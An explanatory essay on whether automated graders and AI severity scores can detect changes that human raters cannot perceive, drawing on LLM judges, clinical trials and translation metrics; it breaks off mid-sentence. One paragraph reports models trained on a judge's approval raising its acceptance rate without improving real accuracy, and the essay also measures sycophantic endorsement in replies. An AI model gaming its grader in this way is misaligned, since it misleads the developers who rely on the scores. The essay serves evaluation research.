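# Whether automated graders can track changes in model behaviour that human raters cannot perceive

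## What an imperceptible change is, and how sensitivity to change is tested

An automated grader is a program that assigns a score or a preference in place of a human rater. Companies that develop language models use graders to compare a new version of a model with the one it replaces, and to compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. A grader can be a learned metric, which is a model trained on past human ratings to predict a quality score, or an LLM judge, which is a large language model that grades an answer against a written criterion. Developers test both kinds by how closely their scores follow reference ratings, the scores that human raters gave to the same material.

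An automated grader can score thousands of answers in the time a person takes to score a few dozen, and its scores sometimes differ between two versions of a model when a human panel's scores don't. The difference might be a real change in quality that is too small for the panel to perceive, or it might equally come from longer answers, new formatting or the grader itself. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the human raters who would normally settle the question have noticed no change.

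In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as the poster's close friend and once as the poster's therapist. Comparing these three settings of one model works the same way as comparing three releases. Two LLM judges from other companies scored the replies on measures including endorsement, which means agreement with the poster's account of what happened and who was in the wrong. Endorsement was 0.21 standard deviations higher than the default in the friend replies and 0.10 lower in the therapist replies.

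Then 94 American adults rated a sample of 90 replies without knowing which was which. On average, they gave the friend replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist replies 2.78, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also did poorly at spotting endorsement, even when asked about it directly. A majority vote of these lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained annotators had both marked.

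The main reason to believe the judges is that they agreed with those annotators. For endorsement, the two judges' weighted kappa with the annotators' average score was 0.63 and 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But this check covered only 60 replies, and the annotators' agreement with each other was just 0.40.

### Four ways to miss a change

"People can't perceive it" covers several different situations, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

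The difference may be too small to detect even with both answers side by side. A rater's discrimination threshold is the smallest difference the rater detects at a stated rate above chance when shown both items. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* (de Vet, Terwee and colleagues, 2006) reports a rule of thumb from research on perception that people can discriminate about one part in seven, which is close to half a standard deviation on a typical health questionnaire. The friend and therapist replies differed in endorsement by 0.31 standard deviations on average, which may partly explain why the raters struggled, although many individual pairs will have differed by more.

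A difference can also be clear when two items are compared side by side but disappear in average ratings, because raters use the scale differently and aren't consistent with themselves. The usual measure here is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and chance. Chi and colleagues put it at 0.08 for a single lay rating of endorsement. The problem is worse when ratings are used to measure differences. For tweets rated in two spellings, such as "See you tomorrow" and "See you 2morrow", *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) reports much lower agreement on the difference between the spellings than on the raw ratings, both among people and between people and language models. Subtracting one noisy score from another keeps the noise of both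 and removes most of the variation that raters agreed on. A grader's good record on single answers is therefore weak evidence that it can track differences between answers.

Sometimes the scale has no room for the change. On a five-point scale there is nowhere to put an answer slightly better than a 4, and the trouble is worst at the ends. Clinical researchers speak of a ceiling effect when more than 15% of subjects get the top score, since, as *Minimal important change and other measurement properties of the Oxford Elbow Score* points out, nobody can then tell those patients apart. Graders have ceilings too. When users complained that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, scored three models with an automated rubric and found no significant difference. All three averaged between 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. Crowded together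 that near the top, the models could have differed in empathy without the scores showing much of it. (There were no human ratings to compare with, and the first author founded the company that makes the grader.)

Sometimes the raters were answering a different question. A person can find a friend's reply helpful because it takes their side, so equal helpfulness ratings reveal little about endorsement. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker example, in which 162 people each worked with one of six models after reading a description that matched, oversold or undersold it. A GPT-5 judge gave higher scores to work that people had produced with the more capable models. But the change in people's impressions of their model had no detectable relation to those scores. It was related to whether the model had met their expectations. Ratings like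 these could miss a large, visible improvement if advertising had raised expectations by the same amount.

Adding raters reduces noise, but it doesn't help with a badly chosen question, and it does little when scores are already at the top of the scale.

### Reliable, valid, and sensitive to change

A scale's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, such as empathy, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or the severity of a disease. A score difference caused by something other than the construct is an artefact. Reliability is freedom from measurement error, so a reliable grader that scores the same answer twice gives it the same score. Validity is a stronger property. COSMIN, an international effort to set standards for health measurement, defines it as how far a score really reflects the construct it is supposed to reflect (quoted in *Systematic review of measurement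 properties of methods for objectively assessing masticatory performance*).

Graders can easily agree with one another without measuring what they are meant to measure. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another far more than the annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The paper concludes that the judges share a pattern of their own. That may be true, but the annotators agreed so little that their average is a poor benchmark. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, even a flawless judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

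Invariance is how reliably a grader's score stays the same when the answers change but the construct being measured does not. Sensitivity to change is how reliably the score moves when the construct changes. A grader that gave every answer a 7 would be perfectly invariant but useless, because it could not detect any change. This is why Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, insist on measuring both.

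### What a version difference is made of

The version difference is the mean score of one model version minus that of another on the same inputs. Write T for the true average quality of a version's answers and b for the grader's bias on them, the average amount by which it marks too high or too low. For an old version A and a new version B:

observed difference = (T_B − T_A) + (b_B − b_A) + noise

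If the bias is the same for both versions, the middle term is zero. A grader that marks everything half a point too high will still get the difference right, and researchers often rely on this. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a judge whose scores averaged 1.7 in one test environment where human scores averaged 3.3. The paper argues that a constant offset cancels because only the difference between two sets of samples was needed. That is correct if the offset is constant, but it varied across environments. In another one, on political questions, the judge and human averages nearly matched.

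Other researchers have found offsets that depend on what the judge is grading. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared four LLM evaluators with an expert panel on simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of the scales, the gap between evaluator and panel varied with which AI counsellor conducted the session. A judge's accuracy can also depend on what it is grading. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, the GPT-5 judge's scores followed those of human raters fairly well on work from Claude models (a correlation of 0.48) and barely at all on work from GPT models (0.18, which could be chance). This difference is a reason not to assume that the judge's errors are the same for both families, although it isn't an offset.

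Correlation with human ratings, the usual check on a grader, can miss a difference in how large a change the grader and the humans report. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) examines source code that a program has reconstructed from finished software, before and after a language model tidies it up. An LLM judge and a human rater ranked the samples in much the same order (a correlation of 0.77), but the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Nearly all the disagreement was over the raw code. With only one rater and 20 pairs, we can't tell which of the two was wrong.

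Training can create a bias where there was little before. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models learned from a judge's approval. Under one judge, the share of held-out answers it accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over training, but accuracy against the answer key, measured on each model's most likely answer, did not detectably rise. A developer who saw only the judge's scores would have reported a big improvement.

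The grader may also change between comparisons. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had successive versions of LLM judges mark the same student essays, and all five version changes shifted the average mark, by as much as 133 points on a scale of 1,000. A grader can also change without getting a new name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 5 every day. On six days the model gave a different date for the end of its training data, and its average score for the reforms was 3.41, compared with 3.67 on 23 other days. Grading answers from both versions of the tested model afresh, with a fixed grader and in random order, guards against such changes, but not against a grader that treats the two versions' answers differently.

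Noise is the easiest term to deal with because it averages out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found modest agreement between people and judges on individual samples, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.60 depending on the trait, and substantially better agreement on averages for whole models. Adding more judges is less effective than adding more answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) notes that using several judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, averaging ten judges still leaves 55% of the error variance of one, and it does not reduce any bias they all share.

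### How clinical researchers test for change

Medicine has had this problem for decades. If a patient's questionnaire score changes by three points after treatment, somebody has to decide whether the patient's health changed too. Clinical researchers call sensitivity to change responsiveness, and COSMIN defines it as an instrument's ability "to detect change over time in the construct to be measured". Under this definition, a questionnaire whose score changes for some other reason isn't responsive.

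Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, defended the older practice of giving two questionnaires to the same patients and calling the one with the larger effect size (the mean change divided by the standard deviation at the start) more responsive. He argued that any difference must come from the questionnaires, since the patients and treatment are the same. He also argued that an outside standard adds nothing, because it cancels when you subtract one questionnaire's error from the other's. The COSMIN group answered with an example in which a treatment should have a moderate effect and three instruments show effect sizes of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. The instrument showing 0.4 is probably the best, and the one showing 0.8 overstates the effect.

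Angst's algebra establishes which instrument's score changed more, but not which changed by the right amount, which is what the dispute over automated graders is about. A grader that shows a difference of 0.3 where a human panel shows 0.05 may be more sensitive than the panel, or it may be overstating the change, like the instrument at 0.8.

To test whether a scale detects change, clinical researchers look for an anchor, which is an outside sign of whether each patient has changed. Potashman, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric properties of the Alzheimer’s Disease Cooperative Study*, tested a scale of everyday functioning on data from a trial with 769 participants. They used other dementia ratings over 36 months to sort people into improved, unchanged and worsened groups, then checked whether scores on the scale had changed to match. Jemec, Herschend and colleagues (2023), in *Psychometric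 validation of the Ostomy Skin Tool 2.0*, used a similar method to test a tool that tracks skin damage around a surgical opening in the abdomen. The tool is partly an automated grader, because it combines patients' answers with an AI program's measurement of discoloured skin in photographs. Jemec and colleagues could find no suitable gold standard, so they wrote new questions asking patients and clinicians how the skin had changed, and used those alongside an older clinical score.

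Researchers can also use anchors to estimate the minimal important change, which is the smallest change that patients or clinicians consider important. One definition quoted in *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* is the mean of the patients' individual thresholds. The estimate depends heavily on the wording of the anchor. In one comparison that de Vet and colleagues discuss, studies that counted "a little" or "somewhat" better as an important change produced a value less than half that of studies that required more improvement.

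The alternative is a distribution-based method, which needs only the spread and the reliability of the scores. It starts from the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical error in one score, where SD is the standard deviation across subjects:

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

The formula includes √2 because a change involves two measurements, each with its own error, and 1.96 because it uses a 95% interval. Take a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8 and an ICC of 0.75. The SEM is 0.8 × √0.25, or 0.4, so the smallest detectable change is 1.96 × 1.41 × 0.4, or about 1.1 points. A single subject's score has to change by more than that before anyone can rule out measurement error with 95% confidence.

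Under the formula, an unchanged subject would show a change beyond this limit only 5% of the time. *A Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of PROMIS Computer Adaptive Tests*, a study of knee-replacement patients, slightly overstates this by describing such a change as having at least a 95% chance of being real. If hardly anyone has changed, many of the apparent changes will be false alarms.

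If the errors are independent, the smallest detectable change in the mean of n items, each measured twice, is the single-item figure divided by √n. With 100 items it falls from 1.1 to 0.11, and with 10,000 to 0.011. An automated grader can score that many items in an afternoon. But de Vet and colleagues stress that a detectable change is not necessarily an important one, and a difference of 0.02 may be statistically clear but too small to matter.

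### A real tenth of a point and a false one

Suppose version B really is better than version A, by 0.1 on a five-point scale. How many ratings does it take to find that out? For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent ratings per version is about

n = 15.7 × SD² / difference²

With human ratings whose standard deviation is 1.0, that comes to 1,570 ratings for each version. Rating both versions' answers to the same prompts reduces the number to about 785 if the paired scores correlate at 0.5, but few panels are that large either. In the study by Chi and colleagues, for example, the estimated gap in helpfulness ratings between friend and therapist replies was 0.10 points, with a 90% interval from −0.08 to 0.27. Based on the width of that interval, the true gap would have had to be about 0.3 points for the study to detect it reliably.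 The study was designed to rule out a gap of half a point, which it did, but it couldn't have ruled out a gap of a tenth of a point.

If a grader scores the answers with a standard deviation of 0.4, the number of answers needed falls to about 250 per version. Machine translation researchers know this advantage of low-variance metrics well. The advantage holds only if the grader still scores the better version 0.1 higher. A grader that only compresses its marks towards the middle shrinks the difference along with the spread, so it doesn't reduce the number of answers needed.

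The grader's scores can also differ by 0.1 when version B is no better than version A, if B's answers are longer and the grader adds 0.1 for length. Again, 250 answers per version give an 80% chance of a significant result. With 1,000 answers per version, the 95% interval narrows to roughly 0.065 to 0.135, but the error remains, and nothing in the interval shows that the difference comes from length.

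A human panel is unlikely to settle whether the improvement is real. With 250 ratings per version, raters would miss a real improvement of this size about four times in five. If there were no improvement, they would correctly find none about 95% of the time. In both cases, the most likely result is that the grader shows a difference and the panel doesn't.

Researchers have not settled how much length biases actual judges. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined the 40 interview answers on which a language model and human raters disagreed most. Ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the model rated lower than people did. But Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges that found negligible bias towards longer answers. Adjusting for length is worthwhile, and it can strengthen or weaken a finding. When Chi and colleagues did it, the friend–therapist gap in endorsement grew to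 0.43 standard deviations, while the gap in how soothing the replies were was no longer reliable. The adjustment still requires some judgment, because it also removes any real improvement that comes from what the extra words contain.

### Why people can't confirm it directly

A grader is trusted because its scores agree with human ratings, but those ratings can't show whether it detects changes that humans cannot perceive. If a panel notices a change, the change wasn't imperceptible, and the grader was hardly needed to find it. When the panel notices nothing, its ratings count equally against a grader that has found a real change and one whose scores are biased by length. High agreement on easier material doesn't solve this problem, because that agreement comes from differences people can perceive. Nor does adding a second LLM judge, which may well share the first one's bias.

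The remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers can test a grader on changes established without it, either by deliberately making answers better or worse, so that the direction of the change is known, or by using tasks with an answer key. But deliberate edits may look little like the differences between one model release and the next. Researchers can also collect finer ratings from trained experts who have a detailed rubric and a specific question, though experts disagree too.

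Researchers can also pool ratings from many ordinary people. Raters can still perceive something below the detection threshold. Someone who picks the better of two answers 52% of the time is doing so, though it may take thousands of comparisons to show it. If raters pick the better answer exactly 50% of the time, they are at chance and pooling doesn't help. Finally, researchers can use outside outcomes, such as a disease that progresses or a bug that surfaces months after a reviewer approved the code. These don't depend on anyone having noticed the change at the time, but they are slow to arrive and usually have several possible causes.

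## Medical severity scores learned from coarse human ratings

Medicine is a good place to test this indirect evidence because doctors often record a gradual disease in a few ordered grades. In retinopathy of prematurity, blood vessels grow abnormally in the eyes of premature babies, which can cause blindness. Specialists grade the vessels as normal, pre-plus or plus, so a baby whose vessels get worse without reaching the next grade keeps the same label. Researchers have trained neural networks on these labels to produce continuous scores, which change even when the grade doesn't, but those changes may or may not reflect the disease.

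### How three grades become a decimal score

A network trained to sort photographs into three grades gives each grade a probability. Researchers can combine the probabilities into one number:

score = 0 × p(normal) + 1 × p(pre-plus) + 2 × p(plus)

A photograph with a 70% probability of being normal and a 30% probability of being pre-plus scores 0.3. One with probabilities of 55% and 45% scores 0.45, although normal is the most likely grade for both.

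In *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, Hoebel, Lemay and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others. An ordinal model splits the task into yes-or-no questions (is this worse than normal? is it worse than pre-plus?) and adds up the probabilities of "yes". A regression model treats the grades as the numbers 0, 1 and 2 and predicts a number directly.

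There are two reasons to expect such scores to order cases correctly within a grade. To separate the grades, the network has to learn features such as how twisted the vessels are, and these usually vary within a grade too. Specialists also disagree about borderline cases, so similar images have different labels in the training data, and the network learns to give them intermediate probabilities.

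But the labels contain no information about which of two normal eyes is closer to pre-plus. A probability can also be intermediate for reasons other than disease severity. For example, a blurred photograph of a healthy eye might score 0.4 because the vessels are hard to make out. Ordinary classification training also rewards confident predictions, which pushes scores towards 0, 1 and 2 and flattens the differences in between.

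### Measuring the distance between two images

Li, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Siamese neural networks for continuous disease severity evaluation and change detection*, used a network that compares images in pairs. It works like this:

1. Two images pass through the same encoder, a network that reduces each image to a few numbers (three for eyes, five for knees).
2. The program calculates the straight-line distance D between the two sets of numbers.
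3. In training, the only label is whether the two images have the same grade (Y = 0) or different grades (Y = 1). The network learns by minimising (1 − Y) × D² + Y × max(0, 2 − D)². This pulls images of the same grade together and pushes images of different grades at least 2 units apart.
4. To score the severity of a new image, researchers measure its distance from each of ten normal images and take the median.
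5. To measure change in a patient, they subtract the earlier score from the later one. They can also put the patient's two images straight into the network, which gives the size of the change but not its direction.

The formula in step 3 penalises any distance between two images of the same grade. If the network still orders cases within a grade, it does so despite this penalty, because the features that separate the grades also vary within each grade.

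Li and colleagues used 4,861 retinal photographs from 870 infants and 10,012 knee X-rays from 3,021 patients in an osteoarthritis study. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Experts ranked 100 images of each kind by severity, comparing them in pairs. The network's distances followed these rankings closely, with rank correlations of 0.87 for eyes and 0.89 for knees.

Much of that agreement comes from differences between grades, which the training labels already contained. Within single grades, the correlations were lower, from 0.36 to 0.60 for eyes and from 0.41 to 0.65 for knees. All eight were positive, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But each grade had only 20 knees, so any single knee correlation below about 0.45 could be due to chance.

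The evidence on change over time is weaker, because Li and colleagues tested the network against changes of a whole grade, which doesn't establish that it can track a change within a grade. Of 38 eyes that had worsened by at least one grade, 36 had a higher score at the later date, as did 145 of the 176 knees that had worsened and 51 of the 52 that had worsened by two grades or more. An ordinary classifier did about as well at detecting when a patient had crossed a clinical boundary.

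The network might also have learned image technique instead of disease. Li and colleagues replied that they had compared each image with normal images from other patients, so distances determined by technique or anatomy would be unrelated to the experts' ranking. That argument addresses technique that varies at random, but not technique that varies with severity, as it would if one hospital with an unusual camera treated most of the sickest babies. For the eye images, a separate program first extracted the vessels, which removed most of the background, but the knee X-rays had less protection. Comparing two visits directly is riskier still. A distance can't be negative, so a new X-ray machine or a slightly bent knee would add to it just as worsening disease would.

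### Checking the decimals against a finer human scale

Hoebel and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, trained a classifier, an ordinal model, a regression model and a Siamese network on the three retinopathy grades. They then tested the models on 467 photographs that five experts had rated from 1 to 9. They also tested a version of each model with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction (50 times here) with random parts of the network switched off each time and averages the results.

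The classifier and the ordinal model tracked the nine-point scale best, but only with dropout. Without dropout, the classifier was the second-worst model. It scored nearly all the photographs that experts had rated 1, 2 or 3 close to the minimum, and its scores for those rated 4 were spread across the entire scale.

The Siamese network put cases in a reasonable order but was poorly calibrated: its scores didn't match the experts' numbers. On a separate set of 100 ranked photographs, its rank correlation was 0.88, slightly above the plain classifier's 0.84. A score like this can show which of two eyes is worse without showing by how much. Part of the mismatch may come from how the scores were converted. Hoebel and colleagues stretched the other models' 0-to-2 range to fit the 1-to-9 scale, but they only added 1 to the Siamese distances and cut off anything above 9. A better conversion might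 have helped, but it couldn't have restored differences among normal eyes where the scores were nearly flat.

They also tested how well the models tracked change. For two photographs of the same infant taken at different times, they compared the change in each model's score with the change in the experts' ratings. The classifier and ordinal model with dropout again came closest, while the plain classifier had the largest errors. Li and colleagues lacked such a test, which a nine-point scale allows because it can register changes smaller than a grade.

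The paper's tiny p-values overstate how clearly the models differ. They come from t-tests on 500 random resamples of the same data, and more resamples would have made them even smaller. For knees, all eight versions had rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.89, with margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07, so the order of the models means little. The advantage of dropout is more convincing for eyes, where it raised the classifier's correlation from 0.84 to 0.94 and the two intervals don't overlap.

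The experts could see the differences in this test once they had a finer scale. The models had therefore recovered information lost in the three-grade ratings, but not necessarily anything that humans could not perceive. If something irrelevant in a photograph made the vessels look worse, it could have misled both the experts and the models.

A test on mammograms depends less on human judgment. Radiologists sort breast density into four categories, and Hoebel and colleagues trained models on those categories. They compared the models' scores for 1,892 images with measurements from Volpara, a commercial program that estimates the volume of dense tissue from the physics of X-rays. The radiologists' categories had a rank correlation of 0.73 with Volpara's measurements. For the classifier with dropout, the correlation was 0.80 using its predicted categories and 0.90 using its continuous score.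 The increase from 0.80 to 0.90 is good evidence that differences in the score within a category reflect real differences in density. But Volpara and the model used the same images, so an unusual exposure could have affected both, and the test didn't cover change over time.

### Before and after a dose of levodopa

Levodopa eases the movement problems of Parkinson's disease for a few hours and then wears off, so patients alternate between an ON state and an OFF state. The time of the last dose and the patient's own report establish the state without anyone rating the patient's walking. A rater or program that scores the walking as worse in the OFF state has therefore got the direction of change right.

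Ramesh and Bilal (2022), in *Detecting motor symptom fluctuations in Parkinson’s disease with generative adversarial networks*, put a motion sensor on patients' lower backs during a two-minute walking test. They trained networks to predict a clinician's score for gait and posture, the sum of five items each rated from 0 to 4. One network learned only from real walks, while another learned from real walks alongside a network that generated artificial ones. The training objective could include the change between a patient's two visits, so these networks, unlike the retinal models, could learn from differences as well as single scores.

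The training data came from 25 of 35 patients at one hospital, each seen once ON and once OFF. Ramesh and Bilal tested the networks on the other 10 and on 9 patients from a second hospital who had recordings in both states. Two clinicians also rated 25 of the first hospital's patients from video. The table gives the share of patients whose score was worse when they were OFF.

| Rater | First hospital, 10 patients | Second hospital, 9 patients | First hospital, 25 patients |
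|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained with artificial walks | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Network trained on real walks only | 100% | 78% | not tested |
| Clinician in person | 100% | 78% | 64% |
| Video rater 1 | not tested | not tested | 68% |
| Video rater 2 | not tested | not tested | 48% |

Ramesh and Bilal conclude that their best network outperformed clinicians, but the evidence is weak. At the second hospital, the difference between 100% and 78% amounts to two patients. The networks' figures are also the best results from several training settings, and the setting reported as best differed between the two hospitals. The comparison with the video raters is weaker still, because those raters assessed a different and apparently harder set of 25 patients. The clinician who was right about all 10 patients in one group was right about only 64% of these 25.

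Whole-number scores also put the human raters at a disadvantage. Giving a patient the same score in both states counted as an error, and a network's decimal scores almost never tie. This is a real advantage of a finer scale, but it means that the second video rater's 48% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. The clinician at the second hospital also did better, with 88%, when the score covered the full examination, including symptoms such as stiffness that a walking test doesn't capture.

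Differences between hospitals can't easily explain the networks' success at the second hospital, since the researchers recorded each patient with the same type of equipment over about six hours. But the patients knew whether their medicine had worn off, which might have affected how they walked. Levodopa can also cause involuntary movements, and a sensor on the back might register those. A network could then identify the medication state correctly without measuring the gait and posture that the score is meant to reflect.

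### One liver trial, read twice

In metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH, formerly NASH), fat and inflammation scar the liver. Pathologists examine a needle biopsy and grade the scarring from stage 0 to stage 4, which is cirrhosis. *Combination therapies including cilofexor and firsocostat* (2021) reports the ATLAS trial, in which 392 patients with stage 3 or 4 scarring took a placebo, one of three drugs, or two of them together for 48 weeks. No treatment did significantly better than the placebo on the main measure, which was an improvement of at least one stage without the disease worsening in other respects.

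Taylor-Weiner, Pokkalla and colleagues (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach Enables Quantitative Measurement of Liver Histology*, rescored the biopsies with a network trained on the stages one pathologist assigned to whole slides. The network assigns a stage to each pixel of scar tissue, so a biopsy might be scored as 50% stage 3 and 50% stage 4. The researchers measured change by multiplying the shift in the average stage by a measure of how much tissue would have to move between stages, and how far, to turn the first biopsy's mixture into the second's.

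Suppose a patient goes from an even mixture of stages 3 and 4 to 80% stage 3 and 20% stage 4. The average falls by 0.3 and 30% of the tissue has moved by one stage, so the change score is the product of the two, −0.3 × 0.3 = −0.09. Patients counted as responders if they reached −0.08, which only one in ten had done in two earlier trials where the drug didn't work. A patient could therefore qualify with an average improvement of about 0.3 stages, while the pathologist's scale required a full stage.

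On this measure, 17 of 63 patients (27%) responded to the combination of cilofexor and firsocostat, compared with 2 of 37 (5%) on placebo, a significant difference (P = 0.008). By the pathologist's stages, 14 of 63 (22%) responded to the combination and 5 of 37 (14%) to placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.30).

The two methods counted similar numbers of responders among treated patients, so most of the gain came from the placebo group. This would be expected if the pathologist's placebo responders were mainly staging errors or patients whose second biopsy happened to sample a healthier part of the liver. It could also be luck, since the difference would not have been significant at the 5% level if two more placebo patients had passed the cut-off. Taylor-Weiner and colleagues also tried a looser cut-off, which gave response rates of 40% and 24% and no significant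 difference (P = 0.13).

Random assignment deals with many image artefacts, because differences in staining or scanning between hospitals should affect both groups about equally. But a drug might change how the tissue looks, for example by clearing fat, without reducing the scarring. Small groups can also start out unequal in ways that staging does not detect. In *Digital quantitation of bridging fibrosis and septa reveals changes in natural history*, all 57 patients were at stage 3, but the drug and placebo groups differed significantly in the average area of their septa, which are bands of scar tissue.

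Tests that don't use the slides provide the best evidence that the finer score reflects disease. Among patients on the combination, those whose blood marker of scarring fell had better change scores than those whose marker didn't (P = 0.008). The same was true for liver stiffness, measured from outside the body (P = 0.029).

Later work on the trial hasn't settled the matter. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* (Iyer, Juyal and colleagues, 2024), a newer program called AIM-MASH rescored ATLAS biopsies. On the trial's main measure of success, the odds of responding were 2.2 times as high on the combination as on placebo, both by the pathologist's reading and when AIM-MASH gave whole stages. Neither result was significant. The program's continuous score showed a larger reduction in scarring with treatment (P = 0.02), but only among 23 patients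 who had met the main measure, 17 on treatment and 6 on placebo. Selecting patients by their response loses the protection of random assignment. The study also wasn't an independent replication, because employees of PathAI, the company behind both programs, helped write both papers. Gilead, which ran the trial, funded the 2021 study.

A scale that detects more changes is not necessarily more sensitive to real change. *Role of artificial intelligence in staging and assessing of treatment response* describes 17 patients who had a second biopsy after treatment. Image analysis found a change in scarring in 76% of them, while pathologists found one in 56%. Without repeat biopsies from untreated patients, nobody can tell how many of the extra changes were measurement error.

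### What regulators have accepted

Two regulators have approved AIM-MASH for use in trials, under its older name, AIM-NASH. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single pathologist to use it as an aid. The program proposes the standard whole-number scores, and the pathologist accepts or rejects each one. The opinion covers only one model of slide scanner and one locked version of the program, and major changes might require a new qualification. Limiting the opinion to one version guards against the shifts in scoring that Sunkavalli found when LLM judges changed version.

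In the validation study, a panel of pathologists supplied the reference ratings. Pathologists using the program agreed with the panel better than those working alone did on inflammation and on ballooning, a swelling of damaged liver cells. On scarring and fat, the study showed only that they were no worse, within a set margin. Pulaski, Harrison, Mehta and colleagues report the same pattern in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024).

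The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified the program in December 2025 as its first AI tool for drug development. The FDA (2025) based its decision on evidence that pathologists using the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. Neither agency approved the continuous scarring score as a measure of whether a drug works. The European agency concluded that PathAI's rescoring of finished trials made results clearer without introducing bias, but the approved use is limited to the standard grades and stages.

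### Whether patients' outcomes matched the scores

Taylor-Weiner and colleagues found that patients who progressed from stage 3 to cirrhosis had higher change scores than those who didn't. This comparison is partly circular, because a pathologist diagnosed the cirrhosis from biopsies, and the network was trained on that pathologist's stages. Clinical events such as internal bleeding, a liver transplant or death would be a better test, but only 22 patients had one. The researchers couldn't test the change score against these events, because patients who had an event before week 48 never had the second biopsy needed to calculate it.

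They could test whether scores from the first biopsy predicted clinical events. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network's scarring score reached 0.73 and the pathologist's 0.65, though the intervals overlap because there were so few events. Iyer and colleagues found a similar gap between the continuous and whole-stage versions of their own program's score, 0.61 against 0.54. Both results concern how ill patients were at the start, so they don't establish that a small improvement in the score makes a later event less likely. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how large a change has to be to matter to patients.

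PathAI announced that its scoring of biopsies from a mid-stage trial of semaglutide showed a significant reduction in scarring, and the FDA has since approved the drug for MASH, as VCU's *AI plus digital pathology could help reveal how MASH progresses* notes. The approval gives some indirect support, but it is for only one drug and doesn't confirm a particular scarring score.

Blood pressure in the vein that supplies the liver offers a more direct check, because it rises as scarring obstructs the flow and doctors can measure it with a catheter. In *A machine learning approach to liver histological evaluation*, researchers trained a network on patients' biopsies to predict this pressure instead of a pathologist's stage. *Machine learning liver histology scores correlate with portal hypertension* (2023) reports that the method predicted the measured pressure, changes in that pressure, and the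 development of varices, swollen veins that can bleed dangerously. All of the patients had cirrhosis, a single stage on the pathologists' scale.

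## Translation metrics and the differences human raters cannot resolve

The quality of a translation depends on what competent readers make of it, so researchers can't check ratings against a physical measurement, as they can check liver biopsy scores against the pressure in a vein. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives many translation systems the same texts, collects human ratings of their output, and scores it with dozens of automatic metrics. Researchers have used this data to study whether a metric can identify the better of two systems when a human panel can't.

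For years the standard metric was BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. chrF does the same with sequences of characters. BERTScore compares the two texts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. COMET is a learned metric, and one version, CometKiwi, works without a reference translation.

### How a biased metric can beat an unbiased panel

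Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treated human ratings and automatic metrics as two ways of estimating the quality of a natural language generation (NLG) system, such as one that translates or summarises text. They defined a system's true quality as the average score it would get from an unlimited number of human ratings. By that definition a human panel is unbiased, because its average approaches the true quality as ratings accumulate. But individual ratings vary widely, so the average from a panel of ordinary size can be well off. A metric's average varies much less from one test set to another, but it may approach the wrong value.

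Anyone choosing between two systems mainly needs to know which is better, so the sign of the estimated difference matters most. In WMT's 2019 data, single ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 28.8 points. With 600 ratings per system, the standard error of the difference is 28.8 × √(2/600), or about 1.7 points. If one system is truly one point better than the other, the human raters will favour the worse system 27% of the time.

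Suppose a hypothetical metric, converted to the same scale, understates B's advantage by half a point and has a standard error of 0.3. It would score the worse system higher only about 5% of the time. If it understated B's advantage by 1.2 points instead, it would score the worse system higher about 75% of the time, and a larger test set would raise that figure towards 100%.

Wei and Jia concluded that metrics can outperform people when the panel is small and when the gap between the systems is small. The second conclusion holds only if the metric's bias also shrinks as the systems get closer, because low variance helps only when the bias is smaller than the true gap. That may well happen when two systems write in a similar way, since a metric is then likely to misjudge both by the same amount.

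### Where the errors come from

To measure all this, Wei and Jia used ratings of 261 systems that translated into English between 2016 and 2019. These gave 1,324 pairs of systems to compare. For each pair they resampled the ratings and the test sentences thousands of times, to simulate running the evaluation again. They then split each metric's error rate into three parts:

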